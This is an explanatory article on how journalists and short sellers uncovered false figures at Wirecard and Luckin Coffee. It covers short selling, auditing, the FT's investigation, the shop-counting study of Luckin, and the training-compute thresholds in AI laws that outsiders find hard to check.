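# How short sellers and journalists exposed false figures at Wirecard and Luckin Coffee, and whether outsiders could do the same for AI compute claims

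## What do short sellers, auditors and journalists do, and what happened at Wirecard and Luckin?

Wirecard was a payments company based near Munich, and Luckin Coffee is a Chinese café chain whose shares traded on Nasdaq in the US. In 2020 both admitted that large parts of their reported figures were false. Wirecard had reported €1.9 billion of cash that probably never existed, and Luckin had reported about 2.1 billion yuan (roughly $300 million) of sales that it never made. Outsiders had publicly challenged both companies' figures before auditors or regulators acted. Reporters at the Financial Times (FT) challenged Wirecard's, and a short seller published an anonymous report challenging Luckin's. AI developers and their suppliers now publish figures about chips, data centres and computing that outsiders find hard to check, and several laws depend on one of those figures.

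### Short selling

Short sellers sell borrowed shares and aim to buy them back later at a lower price, so they gain if the price falls. For example, a short seller borrows 1,000 shares through her broker and immediately sells them for $60 each, receiving $60,000. Six months later the price is $40, so she buys 1,000 shares for $40,000 and returns them to the lender, which leaves her with $20,000. She also pays a fee for the loan. At 5% a year on the original $60,000, the fee for six months is $1,500, which reduces her gain to $18,500. If the company pays a dividend during the loan, she owes that to the lender too. The share prices in this example come from *An Introduction to Short Sales*, a bulletin for private investors from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator; the number of shares and the fee are assumptions.

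If the price rises to $80 instead, replacing the shares costs $80,000, and she loses $20,000 plus the fee. At $180 she loses $120,000, twice what the sale brought in. Someone who had bought the 1,000 shares at $60 could lose at most $60,000, but a short seller's potential loss is unlimited because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise. In practice the broker steps in long before the loss becomes extreme. It holds collateral against the loan, asks for more as the price rises, and closes the trade if she cannot pay.

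A short seller has to be right about the company and roughly right about when everybody else will notice. Wirecard was worth four or five billion euros in 2014, when a hedge fund manager tipped off Dan McCrum, who went on to lead the FT's investigation (Ponsford, 2021, *How the FT proved the pen is mightier*). By August 2018 it was worth more than €24 billion (McCrum, 2020, *Wirecard*). Anyone who had shorted the shares in 2014 and held on was by then down by about four times the money the sale had raised, even though the company's accounts turned out to be false.

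Most short selling serves ordinary purposes unrelated to fraud. The SEC's examples include hedging the risk on shares an investor already owns and supplying shares to meet unexpected demand. US law forbids short sales that manipulate the price, for example by pushing it down to induce others to trade.

### Activist short sellers

An activist short seller bets against a company's shares and then publishes the case against it, rather than waiting for others to find out. On 31 January 2020 Carson Block's firm, Muddy Waters Research, tweeted that it was short Luckin and attached an unsigned 89-page report that it called credible. Bloomberg's *Citron, Muddy Waters Clash on Twitter Over Chinese Coffee Chain* reported that the shares fell by as much as 27% during the day. The China Project's *Luckin Coffee denies fraud allegations that sent stock price tumbling* (2020) reported a fall of 11% for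 the day.

Muddy Waters relied on someone else's research into Luckin. BQ Prime's *Luckin Coffee Fraud Behind Starbucks Competitor's Scandal* reports that its founder, Carson Block, already suspected the company's sales figures but was reluctant to pay the large number of people needed to watch shops and prove anything. Late in 2019, a fund manager who was already running such an investigation approached him. The manager had the evidence but did not want to bear the fallout from the company, so Muddy Waters took the public risk. The Wire China's *The Big China Short* (2020) recounts how other short sellers then took positions and made their own allegations.

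An activist short seller makes money if the price falls, whether or not the allegation is true. Muddy Waters disclosed its position at the start of its tweet, so readers could at least take its financial interest into account. Not everyone does this. In 2008 the head of a German shareholder association published an attack on Wirecard's balance sheet, and the German authorities eventually prosecuted two men who had not disclosed their positions in the stock.

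Disclosure doesn't show whether the claim is correct, though. Citron Research, another well-known short seller, had received the same Luckin report and defended the company less than two hours after the tweet. Ding (2020) reported in *Luckin Refutes Short Seller's Fraud Allegations* that Citron said app download figures, other data and calls with competitors all supported Luckin's numbers. Luckin's own later findings contradicted Citron, but on the day, the two short sellers had reached opposite conclusions and investors had no quick way to tell which was right.

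### Journalists

A newspaper has no bet on the share price. It gains readers and reputation from a true story, but a false one can cost it a lot of money. A company can sue for defamation and, under UK law, claim special damages for the harm it actually suffered. According to Ponsford, the Wirecard story cost the FT well into six figures in legal fees alone. A senior barrister once stopped a story that the reporters thought was ready to print, and for a long time the FT could not use the word "fraud".

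Reporters can also give insiders a reason to come forward, which most short sellers can't. McCrum has called the arrival of whistleblowers the turning point of the investigation, and he doubts that it would have succeeded without them. But journalists and short sellers talk to each other, and the original tip came from a hedge fund manager. Wirecard exploited these contacts by accusing the FT of colluding with people betting against its shares. The FT hired a law firm to examine a London financier's recorded claim that he knew of stories in advance, and the firm found the claim groundless.

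### Auditors and regulators

A company with publicly traded shares must hire an outside accounting firm to audit its yearly accounts. The auditor gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of misstatements large enough to matter to anyone relying on them. International auditing standards require "reasonable assurance" for that opinion, meaning a high but not absolute level of confidence. Auditors test samples of transactions rather than all of them, question management's estimates, and collect some of their evidence from third parties. For example, they get bank confirmations, which are statements that a balance exists, directly from the bank so that the company can't alter them.

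An audit does not guarantee that a company is free of fraud. Auditors must plan for the possibility, but under auditing standards the company's management and board are mainly responsible for preventing and detecting it. Auditors may also accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. When they give a clean opinion, they are not judging whether the business is good or its shares are worth their price. If someone makes specific allegations, a company may commission a special audit to investigate them, separate from the yearly audit. KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, carried one out at Wirecard.

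A securities regulator sets and enforces the rules on what companies must disclose to investors, and it looks for market manipulation and insider dealing. It does not redo the audit. The SEC declared Luckin's registration statement effective before its shares began trading. This allowed the share sale to go ahead, but did not mean the SEC had verified how much coffee Luckin sold. Most enforcement comes after the damage. A regulator's powers over trading also apply to a company's critics. BaFin, the German financial regulator, banned short sales of Wirecard shares for two months in February 2019 and investigated the FT for alleged market manipulation.

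### The two cases in brief

Wirecard started in 1999, helping websites collect card payments, and joined the Dax 30, Germany's main share index, in September 2018. The FT began raising questions about inconsistencies in its accounts in April 2015, in a series called *House of Wirecard*. In October 2019 the paper published internal documents which indicated that Wirecard units in Dubai and Dublin had inflated their profits, and that customers listed in papers for the auditor, EY, did not exist. Wirecard denied that the documents were authentic but, under pressure from investors, appointed KPMG, which reported on 28 April 2020 that it could not verify the arrangements behind most of the profits of 2016 to 2018. On 18 June Wirecard disclosed that EY lacked sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion in trustee accounts (bank accounts that a trustee holds on a company's behalf), about a quarter of the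 balance sheet (Wirecard, *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed*, 2020). Four days later the board conceded that the money probably did not exist, and withdrew its earlier descriptions of the third-party acquiring business, the card payments that partner firms supposedly processed for Wirecard in countries where it had no licence of its own (Wirecard, *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company*, 2020). The company filed for insolvency on 25 June, as it confirmed to its customers (Wirecard, 2020). Its shares fell from €104.50 on 17 June to below €3 after the filing (Warner, *Wirecard files for insolvency, capping a wild week that saw billions vanish*, 2020). Markus Braun, the chief executive until that month, went on trial in Munich in December 2022 and denied wrongdoing (Interaksyon, *The rise and fall of Wirecard*).

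Luckin, founded in 2017, was a much younger company than Wirecard and fell much faster. Luckin Coffee (2019) announced its Nasdaq listing on 17 May 2019 at $17 for each American Depositary Share, a certificate that represents shares in a foreign company (here, eight). The listing raised $645 million, and a further sale of shares and convertible bonds in early January 2020 raised $778 million, according to *Starbucks rival Luckin Coffee plunges 81% as it reveals probe* (Roeder, 2020). The anonymous report, based largely on video of customers in Luckin's shops, came out on 31 January, and the company denied the allegations. On 2 April Luckin disclosed that its board was investigating invented transactions of about 2.2 billion yuan and that it had suspended its chief operating officer. The shares fell by as much as 81% that day. The board's investigators eventually found that 2019 revenue had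 been inflated by about 2.12 billion yuan, and they dated the first fabrications to April 2019, a month before the listing, according to *Luckin Announces the Substantial Completion of the Internal Investigation* (Luckin Coffee, 2020). In December 2020 Luckin agreed to pay a $180 million penalty to settle with the US regulator, subject to court approval and without admitting or denying the charges.

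Outsiders were the first to accuse Luckin publicly, in an anonymous 89-page report. The SEC's *Luckin Coffee Agrees to Pay $180 Million Penalty* (2020) attributes the discovery to the annual external audit and doesn't mention short sellers. The report may still have contributed, since an auditor who had just read its allegations would probably look harder. The order of events is consistent with this but doesn't prove it.

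Luckin's admission came 62 days after the report, while Wirecard's came more than five years after the FT's first article. Some of the gap must be due to what outsiders could see, because anyone could watch people buy coffee in a Luckin shop, but nobody outside Wirecard's circle could check a trustee's bank account in the Philippines.

### Training compute and the laws that depend on it

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions on decimal numbers. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, and it is usually measured in FLOP. This total is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of operations a chip performs per second.

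The H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and that AI developers bought in very large numbers, has a maximum speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No training run keeps its chips at full speed, so suppose one achieves 40% of the maximum, a share that engineers call utilisation. Ten thousand H100s would then perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in the same time would take 100,000 chips.

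Those two totals matter because lawmakers have chosen them as compute thresholds, the amounts of training compute above which a developer has legal duties. Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A general-purpose model above it is classified as having "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents.

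California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Compute from fine-tuning and other substantial later training counts towards the total, so a model can cross the threshold after its original training run ends. Developers of such models must publish a report with each new release and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act also uses 10²⁶ and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

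Under all three laws, the developer is the first to calculate how much compute it used. Its staff know how many chips ran, for how long and at what utilisation, and the logs are on machines that the developer owns or rents. The European Commission can ask for documents and can classify a model on its own initiative, but it starts without this inside information. At Wirecard, EY could write to the two Philippine banks that supposedly held the company's money. The banks answered in June 2020 that the account documents were spurious, and Wirecard collapsed nine days later. Someone checking a training run has no similar third party to ask, except perhaps a cloud company that rents chips to the developer, and can't observe the run in the way that anyone could observe customers in Luckin's shops.

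## How did the Financial Times show that Wirecard's business and cash did not exist?

The FT showed that Wirecard attributed much of its profit to customers that had closed down or had never heard of the partner that claimed to serve them. Its reporters started with public company filings, then obtained leaked internal files and visited addresses in Asia. They never saw the bank accounts that supposedly held the profits. Proof that the cash was missing came only in June 2020, when two banks in the Philippines said the account documents were not genuine.

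### How the fraud worked

A shop that accepts cards needs an acquirer, a firm that collects the money from the buyer's bank and passes it to the shop, minus a fee. Most of Wirecard's third-party acquiring supposedly ran through three partner firms: Senjo in Singapore, Al Alam in Dubai and PayEasy in the Philippines. *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), a report from the Munich trial by the German news agency dpa-AFX, names all three. Prosecutors say Wirecard's managers made this business up. Oliver Bellenhaus, a defendant who ran Wirecard's Dubai unit, has confirmed their account and called the company's figures "synthetic fictions". Markus Braun, the former chief executive, says the business was real and other people stole the profits.

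The paperwork looked like that of an ordinary business. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), each partner emailed Wirecard a quarterly statement of the card payments it had processed and the commission it owed. Wirecard booked the full fee from the shops as revenue and the partner's share as a cost, so the partner owed it the difference. Staff compared the totals with figures on the partner's own screens and accepted differences of up to 5%. KPMG found no sign that anyone had examined individual payments.

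The partners then supposedly paid what they owed, mostly into trustee accounts rather than to Wirecard. This was plausible because Wirecard had promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when card payments had to be reversed, and the money at the trustee served as security. Once a quarter the trustee confirmed a balance for each Wirecard company, without listing any deposits, and the bookkeepers raised their own figure to match. This added about €1 billion to Wirecard's books between 2016 and 2018. For those years, KPMG could trace only €85 million from the partners to bank statements, all of it in accounts at Wirecard's own bank.

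Even the €85 million doesn't prove much. In 2018 Wirecard gave two of the partners unsecured credit lines of €150 million and €100 million. The stated purpose was to let them advance money to shops, but KPMG never received a list of the shops. Wirecard may therefore have sent the partners more real money than it received from them.

### Why invented profit requires invented cash

If a company earns €60 million, that profit has to show up on its balance sheet as cash in the bank, money customers owe it, something it bought, or a debt it paid off. Someone who invents the profit has to invent one of these as well.

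Suppose a company invents €100 million of fees in its first year and a €40 million share for a partner, leaving a profit of €60 million. It records that the partner owes it €60 million. In the second year it does the same. If it recorded no payment, the partner would now owe €120 million, half of it long overdue. An auditor would ask whether the partner could pay, and might make the company write off the old debt, which would wipe out the first year's profit. So the company records that the partner has paid the first €60 million into a trustee account.

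| End of year | Invented profit that year | Partner still owes | "Cash" at the trustee | Total invented assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €60m | €60m | €0 | €60m |
| 2 | €60m | €60m | €60m | €120m |
| 3 | €60m | €60m | €120m | €180m |

The last column always equals the total profit invented so far, while the company's real bank balance hasn't changed. Growth makes the problem worse. If the invented profits rise by half each year, to €90 million and then €135 million, the trustee balance after three years is €150 million instead of €120 million. Wirecard's accounts followed this pattern. KPMG noted that the trustee balances rose roughly in line with the revenue from the partners.

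Wirecard couldn't pay wages with invented cash. Prosecutors say it was losing money and survived on bank loans, which it got by showing the banks false profits. It also had to keep inventing business, because a year without the fake business would have revealed a collapse in profit. McCrum thinks the only ways out were to buy a very large company or be bought by one, and that Wirecard's last plan was to merge with Deutsche Bank.

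For a company reporting false figures, cash has one advantage over unpaid debts, because nobody has to estimate whether a debtor will pay. But cash is also easier to check, because one honest answer from the right department at the bank shows whether the money is there.

### Public filings and a short sellers' dossier, 2015–2016

McCrum started with two theories from two short sellers, that Wirecard laundered money and that its accounts were false. *How the Financial Times Exposed a Billion-Dollar Fraud*, the Global Investigative Journalism Network's write-up of a class he gave for it, explains that he treated the short sellers as secret sources. He generally tested their claims against local company registers instead of quoting them.

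Wirecard had been buying companies across Asia. McCrum told Skinner in *How the Wirecard story unravelled* that the companies' local paperwork showed businesses smaller and worse than the ones Wirecard described in Germany. He also looked up old versions of their websites in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and found that a site might change from tourism to payments shortly before Wirecard bought the company.

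Anyone with enough patience could have repeated this work. It suggested that Wirecard exaggerated what it had bought, but a company can overpay for bad businesses without faking its profits. In the *House of Wirecard* series, McCrum called the company a puzzle, partly to avoid a libel suit and partly, presumably, because he had not yet worked it out.

In October 2015 Wirecard agreed to pay €216 million, plus up to €110 million later, for a group of Indian payment businesses. The seller was a fund in Mauritius that had bought the main company, Hermes, only weeks earlier for about €35 million. The FT questioned the deal in January 2018 and again in December 2019. KPMG found the earlier price in a report that Wirecard's Indian lawyers had delivered three weeks after the signing. Wirecard's managers said they hadn't known that price when they signed and that it wouldn't have changed their offer.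 Neither KPMG nor EY could find out who owned the fund, so they couldn't tell who had ended up with the difference between the two prices.

In 2016 short sellers using the name Zatarra published an anonymous dossier accusing Wirecard of involvement in money laundering. McCrum linked to a short sellers' dossier, evidently this one, in a short blog post without first asking the FT's lawyers. Wirecard's lawyers argued that the link made the paper responsible for any libel in the dossier. According to GIJN, this legal threat stopped McCrum's coverage for more than a year. The episode also allowed Wirecard's press team to say that he was either colluding with short sellers or had been fooled by them.

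The dossier did little to prove the accounting fraud. Even a correct allegation of money laundering wouldn't have shown that the profits were false, since a company can earn real money from illegal business. McCrum has since connected the two, telling Skinner that the accounting fraud got going in about 2010, when the laundering business was doing worse and managers began to fudge the numbers.

### The Singapore files, early 2019

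The first inside evidence came from Singapore. In spring 2018 a whistleblower told Wirecard's compliance department that subsidiaries there were reporting too much revenue, and the company hired a law firm to investigate. The mother of a Wirecard lawyer in Singapore, who had read McCrum's articles, contacted him and urged her son to meet McCrum.

The son first sent the outside law firm's report, which was marked "legally privileged". Wirecard could have used that label to ask a court to block publication, so McCrum looked for the same facts in a document without it and found a slide summary by another Wirecard lawyer, as GIJN recounts. He spent three months going through the leaked files in a windowless office, on a computer with no internet connection.

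The FT began publishing its findings on 30 January 2019. The lawyers had found evidence of forged and backdated contracts, including $3 million of sales by a Hong Kong company that was dormant at the time. They also suspected round-tripping, in which a company sends money to an outsider who uses it to "buy" something from the same group, so that the company's own money looks like sales revenue. Money seemed to have gone from Wirecard businesses in Hong Kong and Singapore, through outside companies, to Wirecard businesses in India. According to the FT, the purpose was to help subsidiaries hit their profit targets and to mislead regulators.

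This evidence was much harder to dismiss than the earlier stories, because Wirecard's own lawyers had collected it. The FT reported at least a dozen suspect agreements, but they were for sums in the millions of euros, small for a group with revenue of more than €1 billion a year. Wirecard replied that the sums weren't material, and the share price recovered after an initial fall. McCrum thought investors were wrong to focus on the amounts. He wanted to know why the finance staff of a huge company were committing odd little frauds, and why nobody had fired them.

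KPMG later confirmed part of the story when it found a group of software contracts with no economic substance. Wirecard conceded that nobody had bought or sold any software under them. The company had already cut its 2017 revenue by €1.5 million because of the Singapore investigations. Neither KPMG nor the lawyers could explain why staff had made the false entries.

### Visits to the partners, and how much depended on them

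The Singapore files covered only one part of the company. The reporters then turned to Wirecard's partners, which seemed to be responsible for huge profits but never seemed to pay Wirecard any money. Stefania Palma, an FT reporter, visited a key partner in Manila that shared an office with a tour bus company, and she found nobody there who appeared to process payments. She also went to the address of a supposed international payments company outside the city and found a retired seaman's house. His family had never heard of the company, McCrum recalls.

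The visits cast doubt on whether firms like these could be handling billions of euros in card payments. A modest office isn't proof of fraud, since the computers that process payments can be anywhere, but the seaman's house is much harder to explain. The three main partners did exist as legal entities. KPMG found all of them in company registers, spoke to representatives of two in March 2020 and received audited accounts for two.

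Another leak showed how much Wirecard depended on the three partners. On 24 April 2019 the FT published figures from a spreadsheet that a member of Wirecard's accounting team had made in Munich in July 2017. In 2016 the partners had contributed €541 million of revenue, just over half of the group's total, and €290 million of EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation), 95% of the total. Wirecard had not told investors in its annual reports that almost all its profit came from three little-known firms.

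A second article in May focused on the Dubai partner. In 2016 the partner handled about €4.2 billion of payments, which produced €173 million of EBITDA. Wirecard processed €62 billion in total that year and, going by the FT's percentages, made about €305 million of EBITDA. That is roughly €4.10 of EBITDA on every €100 processed through Dubai, compared with 23 cents on every €100 processed elsewhere.

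The FT asked where Wirecard had found merchants willing to pay so much. Wirecard had long worked for gambling and pornography sites, which pay higher fees than ordinary shops, so the margin was suspicious but not conclusive. A whistleblower gave the paper a more direct reason for doubt, saying that the Dubai unit's revenue had never passed through its bank accounts.

### Pressure on the paper

Wirecard denied everything, and the reporters investigating it came under pressure. McCrum recalls 28 private detectives following people around London, and says hackers targeted him for years. His wife also faced hacking attempts and smears. Someone offered his editor, Paul Murphy, $10 million to stop the stories. One of the detectives later told the reporters about a plan to plant drugs in McCrum's car and call the police, which the planners had decided wasn't necessary yet.

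The claim that the FT was colluding with short sellers probably did more damage, because sensible people could believe it. McCrum had talked to short sellers, and Wirecard's shares fell when he published. The accusation shifted attention from Wirecard's accounts to his motives. BaFin took Wirecard's side by filing a criminal complaint against journalists, and McCrum had to ask colleagues whether he might be arrested if he went to Germany.

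According to GIJN, the outside lawyers who rejected the claim also found no journalistic wrongdoing. But the FT had commissioned their inquiry, so people who already distrusted the paper had little reason to change their minds. In October 2019, after the inquiry ended, the FT published internal Wirecard documents for anyone to download.

### The customers who did not exist, October 2019

One of the files, an overview of third-party acquirers from July 2017, listed 34 supposed clients of Al Alam for the first quarter of that year. On paper, these clients accounted for about €350 million of payments a month, and 33 of them generated €36.8 million of commission that quarter, equal to 45% of the group's EBITDA.

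The FT tried to contact all 34 companies. Eight had shut down before the 2017 figures appeared next to their names, and another 15 told the paper they had never heard of Al Alam. At most 11 could therefore have been what the spreadsheet suggested.

This was the paper's strongest evidence. The names came from a leak, but anyone could look up the companies or phone them. Wirecard called the documents fake. It also said the 34 names were only labels for groups of customers, each containing hundreds of real merchants. Whistleblowers who had worked with Wirecard in several countries told the FT they knew of no such practice.

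If the explanation was true, Wirecard should have been able to show which merchants belonged to which label. KPMG asked for that list for 2016 to 2018 and never got it. It did receive a different list, for 2019, with 33 companies, and found 32 of them in company registers. But that list didn't cover the earlier years, and a registered company isn't necessarily a customer. KPMG also did its own research on the eight companies that the FT said had shut down. Seven may have closed or stopped doing business by 2017, while another company had taken over the eighth only at the end of that year.

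In December 2019 the FT reported that Wirecard had counted money in trustee accounts as part of its cash reserves. Internal documents linked one partner to €334 million in such accounts in March 2017, when the group reported €1.45 billion of cash and similar assets. The FT couldn't tell whether the group's figure included that sum. Wirecard replied that the accounts were in its own name and that it could use the money at any time.

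KPMG's investigation cast doubt on both claims. By then a second trustee had taken over, and its bank statements were in the trustee's name and did not mention Wirecard. KPMG also found that Wirecard would have faced a penalty for withdrawing the money in the earlier accounts, and doubted that this money should have counted as cash. The FT had no bank statements, so in December 2019 it could show that the reported cash was questionable but could not yet show that it did not exist.

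### KPMG's special audit, April 2020

Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG on 31 October 2019 to answer the FT's allegations. KPMG was to trace individual card payments from the shops through the partners, and then trace the money to a bank. It could do neither for 2016 to 2018. The partners provided no payment data. The original trustee ended its contract in the last quarter of 2019, around the time the investigation began, and stopped answering questions. Without the trustee, Wirecard produced no bank statements for the accounts.

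Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews with key staff. Nearly all the documents it provided were electronic copies that KPMG couldn't authenticate. Wirecard had said there were no formal minutes of its quarterly meetings with the partners before 2018, but on 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished, EY handed over minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG stated that it hadn't checked the authenticity of documents that arrived so late, though it didn't accuse anyone of writing the minutes after the fact.

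KPMG could confirm neither that the partner revenue existed nor that it didn't. This fell short of vindicating the FT, but it was very damaging for Wirecard, because a company with a real business of that size should have been able to prove it in six months.

Two of the tests came out in Wirecard's favour, but they were misleading. Late in the investigation, KPMG received more than 200 million records of card payments for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts. It compared the totals with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of between 0 and 0.017%. It had also found nothing so far that raised significant doubts about the data. But if the business was invented, somebody must have invented the records too, and records made to support a set of statements will agree with them. KPMG warned that its work was unfinished. It still planned to ask merchants to confirm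 payments and to match the records with money received.

The other test was of the accounts at two banks to which the new trustee had supposedly moved the money in December 2019. KPMG received copies of statements for four accounts, each showing a first deposit of €1,000 and a second, much larger one on 16 December. On 4 March 2020 KPMG staff visited one of the banks, where a branch employee told them the bank held the money for Wirecard. Later that month EY received letters, apparently from both banks, that named Wirecard companies as the owners of the money.

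KPMG noticed that the second bank's letters gave balances €1,000 lower than its statements did. It was told that the bank had left out the first deposit because it belonged to the trustee. KPMG still wanted confirmation directly from the departments that handle such inquiries at the banks, not only from a branch or through EY. The pandemic delayed this, and KPMG reported without it. Its investigators had official access and had visited a bank in person, but they still got a false answer.

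Wirecard claimed that the report cleared it. On the morning it received the report, Wirecard (2020) announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Braun told reporters that the allegations "were not confirmed", as Busvine reported for Reuters. A few days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further and described the partner revenues as verified "in the sense of an audit of annual accounts". KPMG had not verified those revenues. Wirecard was relying on balance confirmations from the partners and trustees, evidence that KPMG had just called insufficient.

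### The banks' answer, and how much was missing

The two Philippine banks finally answered in June 2020. All the financial documents for the trustee accounts turned out to be forgeries, according to *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*, a report in the Austrian newspaper Kurier. The FT had been unable to obtain this proof because banks don't normally discuss customers' accounts with newspapers. Its reporters could only keep asking questions until someone entitled to an answer asked the banks.

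Reports still differ on how much money was missing. Wirecard put it at €1.9 billion in June 2020, and Kurier and the German broadcaster ZDF use that figure. The news agency dpa writes that Wirecard had booked €1.7 billion that nobody could find. It doesn't explain the lower figure, which might cover fewer accounts or a different date, though this is a guess. Whichever figure is right, the insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, has found no trace of the money.

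Other figures in the coverage measure different things. Prosecutors put the damage from the fraud at €3 billion. The judges are using a figure of at least €747 million for sentencing, according to Kurier, which also reports that about 50,000 shareholders lost €24 billion.

### The Munich trial

Braun is on trial with Bellenhaus and the former chief accountant, Stephan von Erffa. On 3 December 2026, the 298th day of hearings, dpa reported that the court planned to give its verdict on 14 January 2027. Prosecutors were due to request sentences the week after that hearing. The verdict could still be delayed. dpa-AFX's *Terminprobleme* (2026) reports that Braun wants to give a day-long speech before the verdict and that builders are due in the underground courtroom in the second half of January.

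All sides accept that there was fraud on an enormous scale. They disagree about who committed it and whether the partner business was ever real. Braun says the business was real and that Jan Marsalek, the board member who disappeared in 2020, diverted the profits with Bellenhaus and others. He also points out that he kept nearly all his wealth in Wirecard shares, which he says he wouldn't have done if he had known about the fraud. Von Erffa also denies complicity.

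The judges have made clear that they don't believe Braun. The presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said in September 2026 that the court had found no indication that the partner business existed or that the embezzlement took place, according to dpa-AFX's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). The insolvency administrator has also concluded that the Asian business never existed, the law professor Frank Saliger told Söller in *Wirecard-Prozess*.

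The FT's work also counts against Braun's version, in which thieves took real profits. If they did, real merchants must have paid the fees, and the money must have passed through real accounts before it vanished. Wirecard never produced the merchants behind the 34 names, although sloppy labelling might explain some of those names. Years of investigation have not found the payments either.

The evidence on what Braun personally knew is thinner. dpa-AFX reported that by mid-November no document had emerged that proved his involvement beyond doubt. The chat histories on his phone were gone when he handed it to prosecutors in 2020. Dozens of witnesses abroad couldn't be found, refused to testify or didn't reply. Bellenhaus, who has heavily incriminated Braun, can expect a lighter sentence for confessing, which gives the defence a reason to attack his testimony. Braun's lawyer has said that she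 will appeal if the court convicts him.

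## How did counting customers show that Luckin's sales were inflated?

Researchers working for a short seller watched Luckin's shops from opening to closing in late 2019 and found that the average shop handed over about 230 orders a day, or roughly 263 items. Luckin had reported 444 items a day per shop. When Luckin corrected its accounts in 2021, the new figures for the same quarter also came to 263 items.

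Luckin's customers ordered and paid in its app, then collected the drink at a counter or had a courier collect it. Counting these pickups could expose invented sales because only real sales required someone to collect an order from a shop.

### Why items per shop mattered

Luckin was losing money overall, so investors wanted to know whether its shops covered their own costs. In November 2019 the company reported a shop-level profit of 186 million yuan for the third quarter. The share price more than doubled to about $50 by mid-January, according to TechNode.

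A shop's profit depends heavily on how many items it sells a day and at what price, because it pays the same rent however few it sells. The anonymous report *Luckin Coffee: Fraud + Fundamentally Broken Business* (2020) used cost figures from Luckin's management to calculate that a shop charging about 10 yuan an item had to sell 800 items a day to break even. At 263 items a day, it would make a loss equal to 28% of its revenue.

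### The count

The short seller's team had 92 full-time and 1,418 part-time staff. They worked in 38 of the 53 cities where Luckin operated, and those 38 had 96% of its shops. The researchers wanted a sample with the same mix of cities and locations as the whole chain, so they sorted Luckin's shops by type of location, such as offices, malls, schools and residential areas, before choosing which ones to visit.

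Observers measured sales in store-days, each covering one shop from opening to closing on one day. An observer usually sat in the shop facing the collection counter, filmed it and counted orders. Each customer who picked something up counted as one order. Couriers often carry several orders at once, so the observers counted their paper bags instead. A large order can fill two bags, so this may have made the count slightly too high.

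The team tried to film 1,832 store-days. They discarded any day with more than ten minutes of video missing, which happened when shop staff asked the observer to leave or the equipment failed. That left 981 store-days from 620 shops, with 11,260 hours of video.

Carson Block of Muddy Waters told The Wire China that such a project could cost more than $500,000. At $500,000, each usable store-day would cost about $510.

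### From orders to items

The 572 weekday counts averaged 251.2 orders, and the 409 counts from weekends and public holidays averaged 199.4. Many shops in office buildings close for part of the weekend, so the average shop opened on only 1.79 weekend days out of two. The daily average over a full week was therefore:

(251.2 × 5 + 199.4 × 1.79) / 7 = (1,256 + 357) / 7 ≈ 230 orders

Customer receipts showed an average of 1.14 items per order, and 230.4 × 1.14 gives 263 items. Luckin's reported 444 is 69% higher.

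Luckin had so far published only a forecast for the fourth quarter, of 2.1 to 2.2 billion yuan in product revenue. The researchers divided this forecast by an assumed price of 11.8 yuan per item, by the average number of shops (4,094) and by 90 days, which gave 483 to 506 items per shop per day. The middle of that range is 88% above the 263 they counted. This second percentage is less reliable than the first because it compares a count with a forecast and relies on a guess about the price.

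An error in the figure of 1.14 items per order can't explain the gap. For 230 orders to contain 444 items, the average order would have needed 1.93 items. The researchers calculated from Luckin's filings that the average was only 1.74 even in early 2018, when most orders were deliveries and customers added items to qualify for free shipping.

### Receipts, order numbers, advertising and tax

The researchers also checked Luckin's prices against 25,843 receipts, which they collected from 10,119 customers of 2,213 shops. The average item on the receipts sold for 9.97 yuan after discounts, while Luckin had reported 11.2 yuan for the third quarter. Management had said that 63% of items sold for more than half the list price, but only 28.7% of those on the receipts did.

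The researchers claimed 99% confidence that their average price was within 1% of the truth. This is too confident, because each customer supplied two or three receipts on average, and someone who hunts for discounts tends to do so every time. People who agree to hand over receipts may also differ from other customers, and the size of the sample doesn't fix either problem.

A much cheaper way to count orders, using Luckin's pick-up numbers, gave totals that were too high. Luckin gave each order a three-digit number, and the numbers in a shop seemed to rise by one each time, so anyone could buy a coffee at opening and another at closing, then subtract to estimate the day's orders. But the researchers obtained a message telling shop managers that from 23 November 2019 the numbers would skip at random, for example from 271 to 273. When they tested the method on 151 of the store-days they had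 filmed, it gave an average of 106 more orders a day than the observers had counted.

Skipping numbers doesn't prove fraud, since a company might do it to hide its sales from competitors. But an investor who relied on the numbers would have overestimated sales. Even adding 106 orders to the national average gives only about 383 items a day, still below 444.

The third check was on advertising. Luckin's presentations implied that it had spent 382 million yuan on advertising in the third quarter. It had earlier said that more than half its advertising budget went to Focus Media, which runs screens in lifts and cinemas. But CTR Market Research, which monitors the adverts that actually run, had recorded a sharp fall in Luckin's adverts with Focus Media.

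CTR values adverts at list price, but Focus Media's revenue was only about 8% of list price. The researchers applied that percentage to Luckin's adverts and got 46 million yuan. They assumed that all other advertising spending was unchanged from the previous quarter, at 102 million, which brought the total to 148 million. Luckin's figure was 158% higher. Both steps in the estimate were rough. For the second quarter, the 8% rate gives 115 million yuan of spending with Focus Media, but Luckin's own figure was 140 million.

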